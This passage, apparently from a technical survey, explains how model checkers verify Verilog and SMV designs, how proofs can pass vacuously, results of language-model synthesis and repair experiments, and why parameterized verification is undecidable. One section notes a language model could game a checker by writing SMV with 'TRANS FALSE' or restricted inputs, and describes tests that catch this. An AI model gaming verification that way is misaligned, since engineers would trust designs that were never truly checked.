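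The second fact must hold for all states that satisfy the property, including states that the design can never reach, and this makes many true properties hard to prove. The register in NuSMV's tutorial can store values up to 15, but the counter never exceeds 7. The property "the value is at most 12" is true, yet induction fails because a counter at 12 would move to 13. The tool prints this pair of states, but the pair is not a counterexample because the counter never reaches 12. For the false property "the value is at most 6", the tool prints a similar pair, 6 followed by 7, and the counter does reach both. The output alone does not distinguish the two cases, so a failed induction has to count as unknown.

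*k-induction* strengthens the method by assuming the property for k consecutive states instead of one. The base case becomes a bounded check of the first k steps. In the example of the counter, the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 lead up to 13, but no value leads to 8. This means 13 can never follow six consecutive allowed values, so the proof succeeds with k = 6.

Increasing k does not help for the detector. With two clients, induction does not exclude the state in which `seen` is 01 and `heard` is 00, although the correct detector never reaches it. In this state, the record includes client 0 even though client 0 has not signalled. If no client signals, the design stays in this state and the output stays low, so the property holds for any number of assumed steps. If client 1 then signals, the output goes high and the property fails. Some versions of k-induction require all k states to differ,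 which rules out this repetition and guarantees a proof eventually, though k may have to be very large.

A better remedy is to prove something stronger. An *inductive invariant* is a condition Inv that meets three requirements:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| It is true at the start | `I(s) → Inv(s)` |
| Every clock step preserves it | `Inv(s) ∧ T(s, x, s′) → Inv(s′)` |
| It rules out bad steps | `Inv(s) → ¬Bad(s, x)` |

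For the counter, "the value is at most 7" is inductive and implies "the value is at most 12". For the detector, a suitable invariant is that `heard[i]` is 1 whenever `seen[i]` is 1. Both registers start empty, so the invariant holds at the start. A high output clears both registers, so the invariant still holds. After a low output, a bit of `seen` is 1 only if it was already 1 or its client has just signalled, and either way the matching bit of `heard` is also 1. The output goes high only if every client is in `seen` or is signalling now. By the invariant, every client is then in `heard` or signalling now, so the step is not bad.

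### How IC3 finds the invariant

A person can find such an invariant for a dozen lines of Verilog, but a checker has to find one automatically. *Natural Synthesis* uses IC3, also called property directed reachability, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011. *CIll* (2026), a study of invariants proposed by language models, explains that IC3 maintains a sequence of sets of states, called frames. Frame Fᵢ contains every state that the design can reach within i steps, and usually some that it cannot. The algorithm removes unreachable states until the last frame contains no state from which the design can take a bad step.

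In the detector for two clients, IC3 may encounter the state with `seen` = 01 and `heard` = 00, which permits a bad step if client 1 signals. It uses the solver to check whether any other state in the preceding frame leads to this one. If none does, IC3 can exclude this state. If one does, IC3 repeats the check for that earlier state, one frame further back. A chain that reaches a starting state is a counterexample.

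Excluding states one at a time would take far too long, so IC3 tries to generalize. It drops details from the description of the excluded state and tests whether the argument still works. Here the values for client 1 are irrelevant. A state in which `seen[0]` is 1 and `heard[0]` is 0 can arise only from another state with the same mismatch, and the starting state has none. IC3 can therefore exclude all such states with one *clause*:

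`¬(seen[0] ∧ ¬heard[0])`

The clause removes four of the 16 possible states. A matching clause for client 1 completes the invariant. For 27 clients, `seen` and `heard` together have 54 bits and about 18 quadrillion possible values, but 27 clauses are enough.

After excluding the bad states, IC3 carries forward each clause that still holds one step later. If two neighbouring frames become equal, no clock step leads out of the set of states they describe. That set is then an inductive invariant, which proves the property.

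Given enough time and memory, IC3 always reaches an answer on a finite design, but it may need more clauses or harder solver queries than the limits allow. It may also stop without an answer at a bound the user has set on the search.

IC3 by itself handles safety properties, so nuXmv adds a method called *k-liveness* to check liveness properties. *The nuXmv Symbolic Model Checker* (Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues) describes this method as counting how often a condition can become true. On a run that violates a liveness property, the monitor marks infinitely many steps. If IC3 proves that, for some number k, no run contains more than k marked steps, then no run violates the property.

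To check that a design reports completion, a monitor could choose any starting point and mark each later step at which all clients have signalled since that point but the output has not yet gone high. The correct detector produces no marked steps. A correct design that reports one step late can produce one, so the proof fails for k = 0 and succeeds for k = 1. The faulty design without a `seen` register can produce marked steps forever, so the proof fails for every k.

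A failed attempt at one value of k therefore does not show whether the design is correct. To find liveness violations, nuXmv also runs a bounded search for a loop. According to FBK's *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual* (2019), this search is on by default, and the tool cannot produce counterexamples without it. The script in *Natural Synthesis* leaves it on.

A model checker can have bugs, so its proof is more trustworthy if another program can check it. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) points out that the final invariant can serve as a certificate. A separate checker only needs to confirm that it meets the three requirements for an inductive invariant, which takes far less work than finding the invariant. *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022) extends the idea to k-induction by building a larger circuit that imitates the original and has an ordinary inductive invariant. The nuXmv script in *Natural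 Synthesis* does not request a certificate, so its proofs rely on nuXmv being correct.

### A counterexample worked by hand

For two clients, the violation by the detector that never clears its record looks like this with all the register values filled in:

| Step | `finished` | `seen` | `next` | `allFinished` | `heard` (monitor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 00 | 11 | 1 | 00 |
| 1 | 00 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 00 |

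At step 0 the record `seen` is empty and both clients signal. Combining the record with the signals gives `next` = 11, so the output is high, as it should be. At the clock tick, the faulty line `seen <= next` stores 11 in `seen`, where the correct design would store 00. At step 1 neither client signals, but `next` is still 11 because `seen` holds 11, so the output is high again.

The broken requirement for client 0 is `G (allFinished → X (¬allFinished W finished[0]))`. The output is high at step 0, so the part after `X` must be true at step 1. That part requires the output to stay low until client 0 signals. Client 0 does not signal at step 1, so the output should be low there, but it is high.

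Anyone who has the two rows can confirm the violation from the Verilog and the formula, without using SAT solvers, frames or invariants, even if the checker that found them has bugs. A short table can't confirm a proof, because a proof covers all runs.

The run must meet three conditions. The first is that the translation is faithful, so that the original Verilog would produce the same values. An engineer can test this by simulating the Verilog with the listed inputs and comparing every row. For a liveness violation, the engineer simulates the stem and one pass through the loop, then confirms that the registers have returned to their values at the start of the loop. If they have, repeating the loop's inputs will repeat the same steps.

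The run must also begin in a correct starting state. Here `seen` is 00 at step 0, as the Verilog requires. A printout from a failed induction can look just as convincing, but it may begin in a state that the design never reaches. A language model given such a printout as a counterexample could try to repair a correct design.

Finally, the specification must permit the inputs. The detector's clients may signal at any time, so any inputs are allowed. The run also violates the specification in the published TLSF file, despite its misplaced opening wait, because both clients signal at step 0 and so satisfy the wait. For an arbiter that may rely on its clients to release the bus, a run in which one client holds the bus forever would not show a fault. A formula of the form `A → g` excludes such runs automatically, provided that the engineer has included every assumption in `A`.

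nuXmv can re-execute a stored run on its own model, but this would not expose a mistake made by Yosys. FBK's manual also warns that a run may not be valid for the full model if the tool has first removed the parts on which the property does not depend. This is a problem for models that can get stuck, where a removed part might have blocked the run. A circuit always has a next state, so simulation can fill in the missing registers.

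Readers can also misread the printed run because, by default, nuXmv prints only the values that have changed since the previous step. In the example, the output is high at both steps, so the wrong value at step 1 may not appear in the second listing, and the reader has to carry it forward from the first.

### What a timeout leaves open

*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) gives a detailed count of unknown verdicts. It compares ltlsynt, the tool that won the 2025 synthesis competition, with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Both were tested on 433 specifications from the competition, all labelled realizable. ltlsynt derives its designs from the specification by a method that guarantees correctness. GPT-5 had one attempt per problem, at medium reasoning effort and without feedback from the checker.

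ltlsynt produced 396 designs, which Egolf and colleagues then checked with nuXmv. Within ten minutes each, nuXmv proved 354 correct and timed out on the other 42. It found no violations. Given how ltlsynt works, the 42 undecided designs are very probably correct too, so those timeouts reflect the difficulty of the check.

GPT-5 wrote its designs in two formats, in separate experiments: nuXmv's own input language, SMV, and AIGER. It ran out of tokens on some problems. The other answers came out as follows:

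| Result | SMV | AIGER |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 229 | 150 |
| Violated | 40 | 48 |
| Syntax error | 51 | 145 |
| Timed out | 41 | 0 |
| Total | 361 | 343 |

GPT-5 and the checker shared a ten-minute limit, so a slow answer left less time for the check. To see whether this explained the 41 timeouts, Egolf and colleagues reran those checks with a full ten minutes each, and all 41 timed out again. None of GPT-5's AIGER designs timed out, possibly because it managed only smaller circuits when it had to write out every gate. AIGER designs can be hard to check, though, since the 42 undecided designs from ltlsynt were in that format.

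Egolf and colleagues count only the 229 proved designs as solved. If every proof is sound, this score is a lower bound, because undecided designs count as failures and some of them may be correct. The true number of correct SMV designs is between 229 and 270, or 53 to 62 percent of the 433 problems. Of the designs that nuXmv could decide, 85 percent were correct, but the same rate need not apply to the undecided ones, which may be larger or more complicated. *Natural Synthesis* describes its results as lower bounds for the same reason.

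Comparing two lower bounds can give the wrong ranking, because one system may write designs that are harder to check. The ranking holds here, because ltlsynt would still lead by 354 to 270 even if all 41 of GPT-5's undecided designs were correct and all 42 of ltlsynt's were wrong.

Whether a checker returns an unknown verdict also depends on its settings. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPDR*, studied the version of IC3 in ABC, a widely used program for analysing circuits, and report that it often needs more than an hour and a lot of memory. They trained a neural network to choose IC3's settings from the structure of each circuit. On their benchmarks, the chosen settings solved 90 percent more problems than the defaults and a third more than a commonly used set of improved settings. A design that times out after ten minutes with one group of settings may therefore get a definite verdict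 with another.

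## Detecting passes that prove nothing and failures that are not faults

A checker that reports a violation supplies a run that an engineer can simulate, but it usually supplies no such evidence for a proof, as YosysHQ's *Weak precondition cover and witness for SVA properties* points out. A vacuous pass, in which a property holds only because the situation it describes never arises, therefore looks just like a real proof. Experienced engineers are misled too, and O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Formal verification's greatest bloopers* collects real cases of "formally proven" designs that turned out to contain errors.

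### Triggers that never occur

The detector's later waiting requirement, `G (allFinished → X (¬allFinished W finished[i]))`, restricts the design only after a step where `allFinished` is high. A detector that always keeps `allFinished` low therefore passes it vacuously, and passes the assertion `allFinished |=> seen == 0` for the same reason. Many lists of assertions contain no liveness property that would reject this design.

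The remedy is a *reachability check*, which searches for a run in which the trigger occurs. SymbiYosys (SBY), YosysHQ's open-source program for running Yosys together with various solvers, has a `cover` statement for this purpose. Given `cover(allFinished)`, it looks for the shortest run with a high output. Engelhardt, in *Assertion Based Formal Debugging During RTL Development*, explains that a cover is internally the same as asserting the opposite. A checker without cover statements can thus do the same job by trying to prove this formula, where A stands for the assumptions:

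`A → G ¬allFinished`

Here the engineer wants a violation, because the counterexample is a run that satisfies the assumptions and reaches the trigger. A proof would mean that the trigger never occurs, so every property that depends on it passed vacuously.

A property can pass without being tested even when its trigger is reachable. The arrow `|=>` requires something to hold one step after the trigger, and badly chosen assumptions may allow no such step. Engineers can therefore also ask the model checker for a *witness*, a run in which the trigger occurs and the rest of the property then holds.

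Both tests detect only properties that are vacuous on every run. The detector that wrongly forces its output high at step 0 passes the published TLSF specification because the misplaced opening wait keeps this error from counting as a violation on most runs. But if all clients signal at step 0, the wait is satisfied and the output should be high. A reachability check would find that run and give no warning.

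### Assumptions that exclude too much

SBY does not treat reset signals specially, so engineers add an assumption that the reset is active at the start. Suppose another assumption, left over from an earlier experiment, keeps the reset inactive at every step. No run satisfies both assumptions, so no run can violate an assertion, and every assertion passes.

SBY has a consistency check for such cases. According to YosysHQ's *FAQs relating to SBY*, its main engine can check whether at least one run of each length it examines obeys all the assumptions. The check is on by default, but `--nopresat` turns it off.

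The consistency check misses many cases in which the assumptions are consistent but too strong. For example, if the leftover assumption is that no client ever signals, the detector can stay in its starting state forever. Runs of every length then exist, so the check passes even though the output can never go high. `cover(allFinished)` would reveal this problem.

With LTL, the engineer can ask the checker to prove `¬A`, which means that every run of the finished design violates the assumptions `A`. If the proof succeeds, every guarantee passed vacuously. This test also detects a design that always forces its environment to break an assumption. The nuXmv script in *Natural Synthesis* runs neither this test nor a reachability check. The omission does not distort the benchmark scores, because TLSF's rules count a design that makes the assumptions false as correct. However, an engineer who intended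 to use such a design would want to know that it does this.

Some assumptions get past both tests. Suppose an engineer assumes that the two clients of a detector always signal together:

`G (finished[0] ↔ finished[1])`

The output goes high in some runs that satisfy this assumption. But the faulty detector with no `seen` register now passes all three requirements, because it fails only when the clients signal at different times. As a safeguard, Engelhardt notes that a simulator also evaluates assumptions and reports violations. Simulating the detector with its real clients would soon show that they signal at different times. YosysHQ also advises placing assumptions on a design's external inputs and outputs rather than its internal signals.

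Assertions about software can also be proved vacuously. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) shows that computing a proof's coverage can reveal such assertions with no extra work for the programmer.

### Designs that stop, refuse inputs or guess

An LTL formula concerns infinite runs, so it does not apply to a run that ends in a state with no next state. Such runs can occur in SMV, where a designer may write arbitrary conditions linking one state to the next, but not in Verilog translated to AIGER, where every register always has a next value.

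*nuXmv debugging models* (Magnago, 2020) gives an example with two variables, x and y. One rule requires the next x to be 0 if x is 2, and the other requires it to be 1 if y is `a`. When x is 2 and y is `a`, the rules contradict each other and the model has no next state. nuXmv's `check_fsm` command reports this state.

A language model could, deliberately or by accident, write a design that satisfies every LTL formula only because it has no infinite runs. Adding the single line `TRANS FALSE` to an SMV design would do this, since no state would then have a successor. Egolf and colleagues, who had models write designs in SMV, therefore ran nuXmv with the option `-ctt`, which tests whether the transition relation is *total*, meaning that every state has at least one successor.

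Totality does not guarantee that a design accepts every input. Suppose an SMV detector keeps its output low and includes a condition that client 0 never signals. Every state still has a successor, reached while client 0 is silent. The output never goes high too early, and since client 0 never signals, the detector never has to report completion. The design therefore satisfies the whole specification by forbidding an input it should handle. Egolf and colleagues prevented this by prohibiting `TRANS` and `INIT` sections in their prompt and checking that the designs contained none. A reachability check for `finished[0]` would also detect the problem.

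SMV can also leave a register's initial or next value unspecified. If such a design accepts every input, a proof is still somewhat useful because the checker tried every possible value, but someone must choose the values before the design describes a circuit. A proof can mislead when the design also restricts its inputs. For example, no real circuit can make its current output always equal the next step's input, but an SMV design can pick an arbitrary output and then allow only the matching input at the next step. Every remaining infinite run then meets the requirement. The design also passes the totality check, because one input is still allowed after each output.

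Egolf and colleagues tested for open choices by *self-composition*. They gave two copies of each design the same inputs and used nuXmv to prove that the copies' registers agree in every reachable state. If a design leaves a value open, the copies can take different values, and the checker returns a run in which their registers differ. The guessing design would fail immediately. Because this check takes a lot of computation, the researchers ran it only on designs that had already passed. nuXmv proved 225 of GPT-5's 229 designs deterministic and timed out on the other four, which the researchers confirmed by hand. It also proved all 50 solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller open model, deterministic. The prompt required explicit starting and next values for every register, which evidently kept the models from leaving choices open.

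A useless design can also satisfy a liveness property. YosysHQ describes a design that deadlocks but starts again when a 64-bit counter overflows. It satisfies the property "something eventually happens", but at a billion clock steps per second the overflow takes about 585 years. YosysHQ recommends replacing most liveness properties with a deadline, but the detector's completion requirement doesn't have one.

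### Assertions that never reach the checker

Tran got a pass on a faulty design for a more basic reason. Yosys had dropped the assertions attached with `bind`, so the checker had nothing to check. Yosys began ignoring `bind` silently in 2021, when a developer made it parse the syntax. That change, YosysHQ's *Add support for parsing the SystemVerilog 'bind' construct*, "doesn't do anything useful yet", according to its description, and the code includes a comment to ignore the construct. A follow-up, YosysHQ's *Generate an RTLIL representation of bind constructs*, stored the directive internally but left the attachment for later. Before 2021, Yosys did not recognize `bind` and would have been more likely to report an error, which is safer than a pass.

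YosysHQ's *Formal extensions to Verilog* says that `bind` works with Verific, a separate program for reading SystemVerilog. YosysHQ's *SystemVerilog, VHDL, SVA* says this feature is part of the company's commercial package. An engineer who moved a working set of assertions from the commercial package to the free one could therefore lose all of them and see only passes.

Tran's system avoids the loss by inserting its assertions just before the module's last line. Another precaution is to count the assertions in the model that Yosys sends to the solver. A count that is zero or lower than expected reveals the loss before any proof starts.

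### Checking a faulty design first

Tran confirmed the loss by checking the same faulty design with and without `bind`, which suggests a general routine of running the same scripts on a design with a known fault before trusting a pass. If the scripts lose the assertions, or the assumptions contradict each other, the faulty design will pass too, so the engineer can detect the problem without first knowing its cause.

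A single faulty design tests only the properties that its fault should break, so each requirement needs its own. The detector needs at least three:

| Planted fault | Requirement that should fail |
|---|---|
| An extra register forces the output high at step 0 | Opening wait |
| The design never clears its record | Later wait |
| The output is always low | Report of completion |

The design in the first row would pass under the published specification. That pass would reveal the misplaced opening wait, which neither a reachability check nor a consistency check detects. Adding the detector with no `seen` register as a fourth test would also reveal the harmful assumption that clients always signal together.

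According to YosysHQ's *Reference for .sby file format*, setting SBY's `expect` option to `fail` makes the program return an error code if the design unexpectedly passes. When the design does fail, someone should still read the counterexample once, because the failure may have a different cause from the one intended, such as a missing reset.

Software can also plant the faults. Mutation Cover with Yosys (MCY) makes many small changes to a design and reports which ones its tests fail to catch. ZipCPU's *Formally verifying register handling* (2020) describes trying MCY on a processor and a bus interface, and finding it unsettling how much the testbenches had not been checking. Some changes leave the design's behaviour the same, so an uncaught change is a reason to look more closely, not proof that a property is missing.

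The routine tests the scripts and the specification, but a new design can still be stuck or never reach a trigger. Each new design therefore needs its own reachability check, even if the routine caught every planted fault.

### A repair system that requires more than a proof

Tran built these precautions into an automatic repair system, published in July 2026. The system takes an English specification and a faulty module. A language model extracts the module's ports and proposes properties in a restricted format that allows seven types of property, such as "these signals are never high together". Ordinary software then translates the properties into valid assertions, and SBY checks the module. If an assertion fails, the language model analyses the counterexample, edits the module and reviews the edit before the next check.

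The system accepts a repair only if SBY proves every assertion by k-induction and reaches every cover statement. If the proofs succeed but a cover fails, the system marks the result as vacuous and has the model write new properties.

Tran tested the system with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on six small modules with one planted fault each. The system ran five times on each module, with up to ten rounds of checking per run. An exhausted API quota spoiled two of the runs on the queue module.

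| Module | Repairs accepted | Average time | Tran's explanation of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic unit | 5 of 5 | 16.5 s | |
| 8-bit counter | 0 of 5 | 47.8 s | The reachability check stopped too early |
| Arbiter | 0 of 5 | 86.7 s | The specification contradicts the module |
| Serial transmitter | 0 of 5 | 125.3 s | The fault spans several clock cycles |
| Queue | 0 of 3 | 108.7 s | The fault spans several clock cycles |
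| Bus interface | 0 of 5 | 127.1 s | Fixing one property breaks another |

The arithmetic unit computed "and" where it should have computed "or". The model had written one property for each of the four operations and another for the zero flag, so the failed property identified the faulty operation. The repair changed one character, and the second check proved the repair correct. This kind of fault was the easiest to find because the unit has no registers, so its output depends only on the current inputs.

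The arbiter's specification required round-robin service, in which clients take turns. This requires storing whose turn it is, but the module was declared as pure logic without registers. GPT-4o wrote properties that matched the English specification. The counterexamples were correct for those properties, but no edit could have removed them all without adding registers.

On the serial transmitter and the queue, GPT-4o found no valid repair in ten rounds, which Tran attributes to weak reasoning about behaviour over several cycles. On the bus interface, Tran says that a change made to satisfy one property could break another. Faulty properties could also explain both results. Tran does not report checking the generated properties on the original modules, before the faults were planted. If an original module failed, the properties would be wrong or contradictory, and the model's ability to repair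 designs would not be the limiting factor.

Tran acknowledges that testing one model on six modules, with one fault in each, is too little to estimate a success rate. GPT-4o is also old enough that its trouble with multi-cycle faults is weak evidence about current models. The problems with dropped assertions and the counter are more lasting lessons, because neither depends on which model wrote the repair.

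### A correct repair marked as failed

GPT-4o repaired the counter, and SBY proved all its assertions, but Tran's system rejected the result because of a cover statement for the wrap-around state, in which the counter holds 255. That state is far beyond SBY's default search limit of 20 cycles. SBY reports a cover as failed if it does not reach the state within that limit, even if the design can reach it later.

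The system treated this unknown result as evidence of a vacuous pass, so it kept asking the model to rewrite adequate properties until it had used all ten rounds. Reclassifying the counter's five runs as successes would raise the total from 5 to 10 of the 28 valid runs.

A search limit above 256 would have avoided the false alarm. For a wide counter, searching deep enough becomes impractical, but an engineer could instead use an unbounded method such as IC3 to try to prove that the counter never holds its top value. A counterexample would show a run that reaches that value, and a proof would show that the state is unreachable. The method may also give no answer. Tran suggests adapting the search depth to the design and separating unreachable covers from vacuous assertions.

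Running the scripts on a design known to be correct would also have revealed the problem, because the original counter would have failed in the same way. The same test might have exposed the arbiter's impossible properties. A trustworthy set of scripts should accept a correct design and reject the faulty ones.

The way properties are written can cause other false failures in SBY:

- **Missing reset.** Because SBY gives resets no special treatment, it may report a run in which a design that needs a reset never receives one. The remedy is to assume a reset at the start. YosysHQ advises leaving the signal free afterwards, since holding it inactive would hide faults that follow a later reset.
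- **Undefined history.** The function `$past` gives a signal's value one clock step earlier, and at the first step that value is arbitrary. An assertion that `seen` always matches a value calculated from the previous step can therefore fail at once on a correct detector.
- **Late assumptions.** An assertion checked continuously can fail before an assumption tied to the clock edge takes effect. Writing both in the same style removes the mismatch.

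SBY stores the trace of a failed induction in a file named `trace_induct.vcd`, so a repair system can recognize the file and avoid sending it to the language model as a counterexample.

### Checklist for a reported pass

| Ask for | Doubt the pass if |
|---|---|
| The number of properties the checker received | It is lower than the number the engineers wrote |
| Results for known good and known faulty designs, using the same scripts | A good design fails or a faulty one passes |
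| A run that reaches each trigger | The checker proved that none exists, or nobody looked |
| A run that satisfies all the assumptions, and the reason for each assumption | No such run exists, or the real surroundings can break an assumption |
| For designs in SMV, the totality and determinism results and the source text | A check is missing, or the text restricts the inputs |
| The method of proof and any search limit | The checker only searched up to a limit |
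| The longest acceptable wait for each "eventually" | Nobody has set one |

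## Why passing at every size tried does not prove a design for all sizes

A company that reuses the same Verilog code in many chips needs it to work for every number of clients, n, that an engineer might choose later. A model checker cannot check this directly, because it examines finite circuits, and the detector becomes one only when n has a value. The code with n left open is a *parameterized design*, and the circuit for one value of n is an *instance*.

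### A claim about every permitted size

Let D(n) be instance n of the design, and let φ(n) be the specification expanded for the same size. The claim to prove is:

`for every permitted n, D(n) satisfies φ(n)`

Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues (2015), in *Decidability of Parameterized Verification*, call the task of deciding such claims parameterized model checking.

The specification grows with the design. The detector has 2n + 1 requirements. *Parameterized Synthesis* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2014) gives the example of an arbiter that must eventually grant every request and never grant two clients at once. With 27 clients, the arbiter has 27 requirements about single clients and 351 about pairs.

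A script has to use the same number of clients, n, for the design and the specification. If it expands the detector's formulas for 8 clients but leaves the Verilog at a default of 27, the output also depends on 19 clients that the formulas do not mention, and the checker reports that a correct detector fails to announce completion.

If D(n) violates φ(n) at even one permitted size, the claim is false, however many other sizes pass. Proofs for n = 1 to 100 leave the instance with 101 clients unchecked, and that instance is a different circuit with a different specification. A finite list of passes therefore proves the claim only together with an argument that covers the remaining sizes, unless the specification permits only finitely many sizes and all of them have been checked. For example, if the detector only ever has to serve 1 to 27 clients, 27 proofs, one for each size, prove the claim.

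Chip designers had this problem long before language models wrote Verilog. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (2014) describes teams that replace the fixed numbers in an old design with parameters. They can prove that the new design behaves like the old one at the default values, but they have to verify every other valid setting separately. Similarly, *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) explains that when a program generates a family of circuits, checking a property for one configuration does not establish it for the others.

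A failure at some size disproves the claim only if the specification permits that size. At n = 0, the correct detector declares its input as `[-1:0]`, which Verilog treats as two bits wide. With zero clients, there is nobody to wait for, so the specification requires the output to go high again and again. If both input bits stay low, the output stays low, and the checker correctly reports a violation. Nobody needs a detector for zero clients, so it is sensible to restrict the specification to n ≥ 1 and keep the Verilog unchanged.

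Other designs have less obvious limits. Bertrand, Ghorpade and Rubin (2026), in *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems*, study algorithms in which n processes must cooperate although up to t of them are faulty. A typical condition is 3t < n. If such an algorithm fails with three processes, one of them faulty, the failure is not a bug, because 3 is not less than 3. A feedback loop that ignored the condition would prompt the language model to repair a correct algorithm, which may be impossible.

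### A detector that works for up to seven clients

The following detector keeps the same record as the correct one, but it counts the clients that have finished and compares the count with n:

```verilog
module detector #(parameter n = 3) (
  input          clk,
  input  [n-1:0] finished,
  output         allFinished
);
  reg  [n-1:0] seen = 0;
  wire [n-1:0] next = seen | finished;

  reg  [2:0] count;             // three bits: 0 to 7
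  integer i;
  always @(*) begin             // add up the 1s in next
    count = 0;
    for (i = 0; i < n; i = i + 1)
      count = count + next[i];
  end

  assign allFinished = (count == n);

  always @(posedge clk)
    seen <= allFinished ? 0 : next;
endmodule
```

`count` is a three-bit wire. Although it is declared with the keyword `reg`, it stores nothing between steps, because the circuit recomputes it from `next` at every step. Three bits can hold only the numbers 0 to 7, so adding 1 to 7 gives 0.

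| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count` when all clients have finished | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Verdict | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved | violated | violated |

For n up to 7, `count` equals n exactly when every client has finished, so the design behaves like the correct one. With eight or more clients, `count` never reaches n, so the output never goes high.

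The counterexample at n = 8 is short:

| Step | `finished` | `seen` | `next` | `count` | `allFinished` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11111111 | 00000000 | 11111111 | 000 | 0 |
| 1 | 11111111 | 11111111 | 11111111 | 000 | 0 |

All eight clients signal at every step. After step 0 the record is full, and the design does not clear it because the output is low. Step 1 therefore leads back to the same state and repeats forever, making step 0 the stem and step 1 the loop. The run violates the requirement to report completion, since every client keeps signalling and the output stays low. The other 16 of the 17 checks pass because the output never goes high, so it cannot go high too early.

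A more thorough check at a smaller size would not have found the fault. The proof at n = 7 already covers runs of every length, so the fault does not exist in that circuit. The 8-bit counter in Tran's experiments, by contrast, needed a deeper search.

Testing more sizes does not remove the problem. If the declaration is `[4:0]` instead of `[2:0]`, the count wraps at 32 and the design is correct for 1 to 31 clients. It therefore passes at every size used for the detector in the synthesis competition, the largest of which is 27. With `[15:0]`, the smallest failing size is 65,536. For any finite list of sizes, a design with a wide enough count passes at all of them and still fails at a larger size.

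*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), a benchmark of design and verification tasks, reports that language models tend to neglect bit widths. Its example is an arithmetic unit that assigns the results of four-bit logic operations to an eight-bit output. This is harmless for AND, OR and XOR, but Verilog widens the operand of NOT to eight bits before inverting it, so the upper four bits come out as 1.

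Review by a second model is not a reliable safeguard either. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested whether models could judge if Verilog code was correct. One faulty design assigned the number 20 to a four-bit state code. Four bits hold at most 15, so the code became 4, which already belonged to another state, and 352 of 1,215 test comparisons failed. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 mini both missed the fault. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected another design that was correct, on the mistaken grounds that a shift would lose the upper bits.

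### Why no algorithm can decide the general question

The wrapping count shows that no single largest size is enough for all designs. There is also no program that can read any given design and work out how far to test it, which can be proved using the halting problem. For the `[15:0]` version, such a program would have to output 65,536 or more.

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned over one cell, and a control state, which is one of finitely many. At each step, the machine looks up its control state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table of rules. The table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head (left or right), and the next control state. Some machines enter a halting state and stop, while others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can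 decide, for every machine, whether it will halt.

Software can translate any such machine M, starting on a blank tape, into a parameterized Verilog design in which n is the number of tape cells. The design needs these registers:

| Register | Content |
|---|---|
| `symbol[i]`, for each cell i | The symbol in that cell |
| `head[i]`, for each cell i | 1 if the head is on that cell |
| `control` | The machine's control state |

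At the start, the head is on the middle cell. Each clock step carries out one step of M. An output called `flag` goes high when `control` reaches the halting state. If the head would move off either end of the n cells, the design freezes with `flag` low. The specification is the same at every size:

`G ¬flag`

Suppose M halts after T steps. The head moves at most one cell per step, so 2T + 1 cells give it enough room on both sides. The instance with n = 2T + 1 carries out the whole computation and raises the flag, which violates the specification.

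Suppose M never halts. For every n, the instance either simulates M forever or runs out of cells and freezes. The flag stays low in both cases, so every instance satisfies the specification.

The flag therefore never rises at any n exactly when M never halts. No algorithm can decide such claims for all parameterized designs, because it could then also decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which is impossible. Such problems are called *undecidable*. A model checker can still decide each instance, given enough time and memory, because each is a finite circuit. The difficulty comes entirely from having infinitely many instances.

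The smallest failing size can be very large even when the design is short. One Turing machine has five control states and two symbols, so its rules fit in a table of ten entries, yet it runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts and leaves 4,098 ones on a tape that began with none. The corresponding design passes at every size below 4,098 because a shorter tape could not hold that many ones.

The same argument shows that no general program can choose the largest size to test. For every design there is some number N such that passing at all permitted sizes up to N implies passing at every permitted size. If the design fails somewhere, N can be its smallest failing size, and if it never fails, any number will do. But if a program could compute such an N from the design and its specification, a model checker could check the finitely many instances up to N and thereby determine whether M halts,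 which no program can do for every M. For some restricted families of designs, researchers have proved that a particular N, called a *cutoff*, is enough.

### How far the impossibility reaches

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that the general problem is undecidable. Esparza (2014) sketches a version of the proof in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, in which each tape cell is a small program that exchanges messages with its neighbours.

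The problem stays undecidable under much tighter restrictions than those on the Turing-machine design, which may look too artificial to matter for real circuits. In 1988, Ichiro Suzuki showed that this is true even for identical components in a one-way ring that communicate only by passing a single token, which carries a value from one component to the next. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, outlines another common proof, which uses a machine with two counters instead of a tape. One component controls the machine, and n others together store the counter values. A counter cannot exceed n in n steps, so a system with n + 1 components can simulate the machine for n steps.

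Some restrictions make the problem decidable. Esparza considers crowds of identical components that have no identifying numbers and no information about how many there are. If each component communicates by broadcasting messages to all the others, an algorithm can decide whether any component ever reaches an unsafe state, for crowds of every size. In the worst case, the algorithm's running time grows faster than any primitive recursive function, a class that includes towers of exponentials. Bloem and colleagues report that the question remains undecidable for liveness properties in these broadcast systems.

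Verilog designs usually do not meet such restrictions, because their clients are numbered, client 0 can be treated differently from the rest, and n itself may appear in the logic, as in `count == n`.

The undecidability result applies only to methods that must work for every design. A person or a program may still be able to prove a particular design correct at all sizes, and such a proof is not hard for something as regular as the correct detector. Likewise, a language model that writes a parameterized detector has solved one easy case of a problem that is undecidable in general.

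Guessing a design and checking it at a fixed size avoids the doubly exponential search of synthesis. But finding a design that works at all sizes is undecidable, as Jacobs and Bloem proved for components in a token ring, and checking a guessed design at all sizes is also undecidable in general. A language model can still guess a design, but no checker can confirm every correct design, however long it runs.

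### Trying sizes in turn

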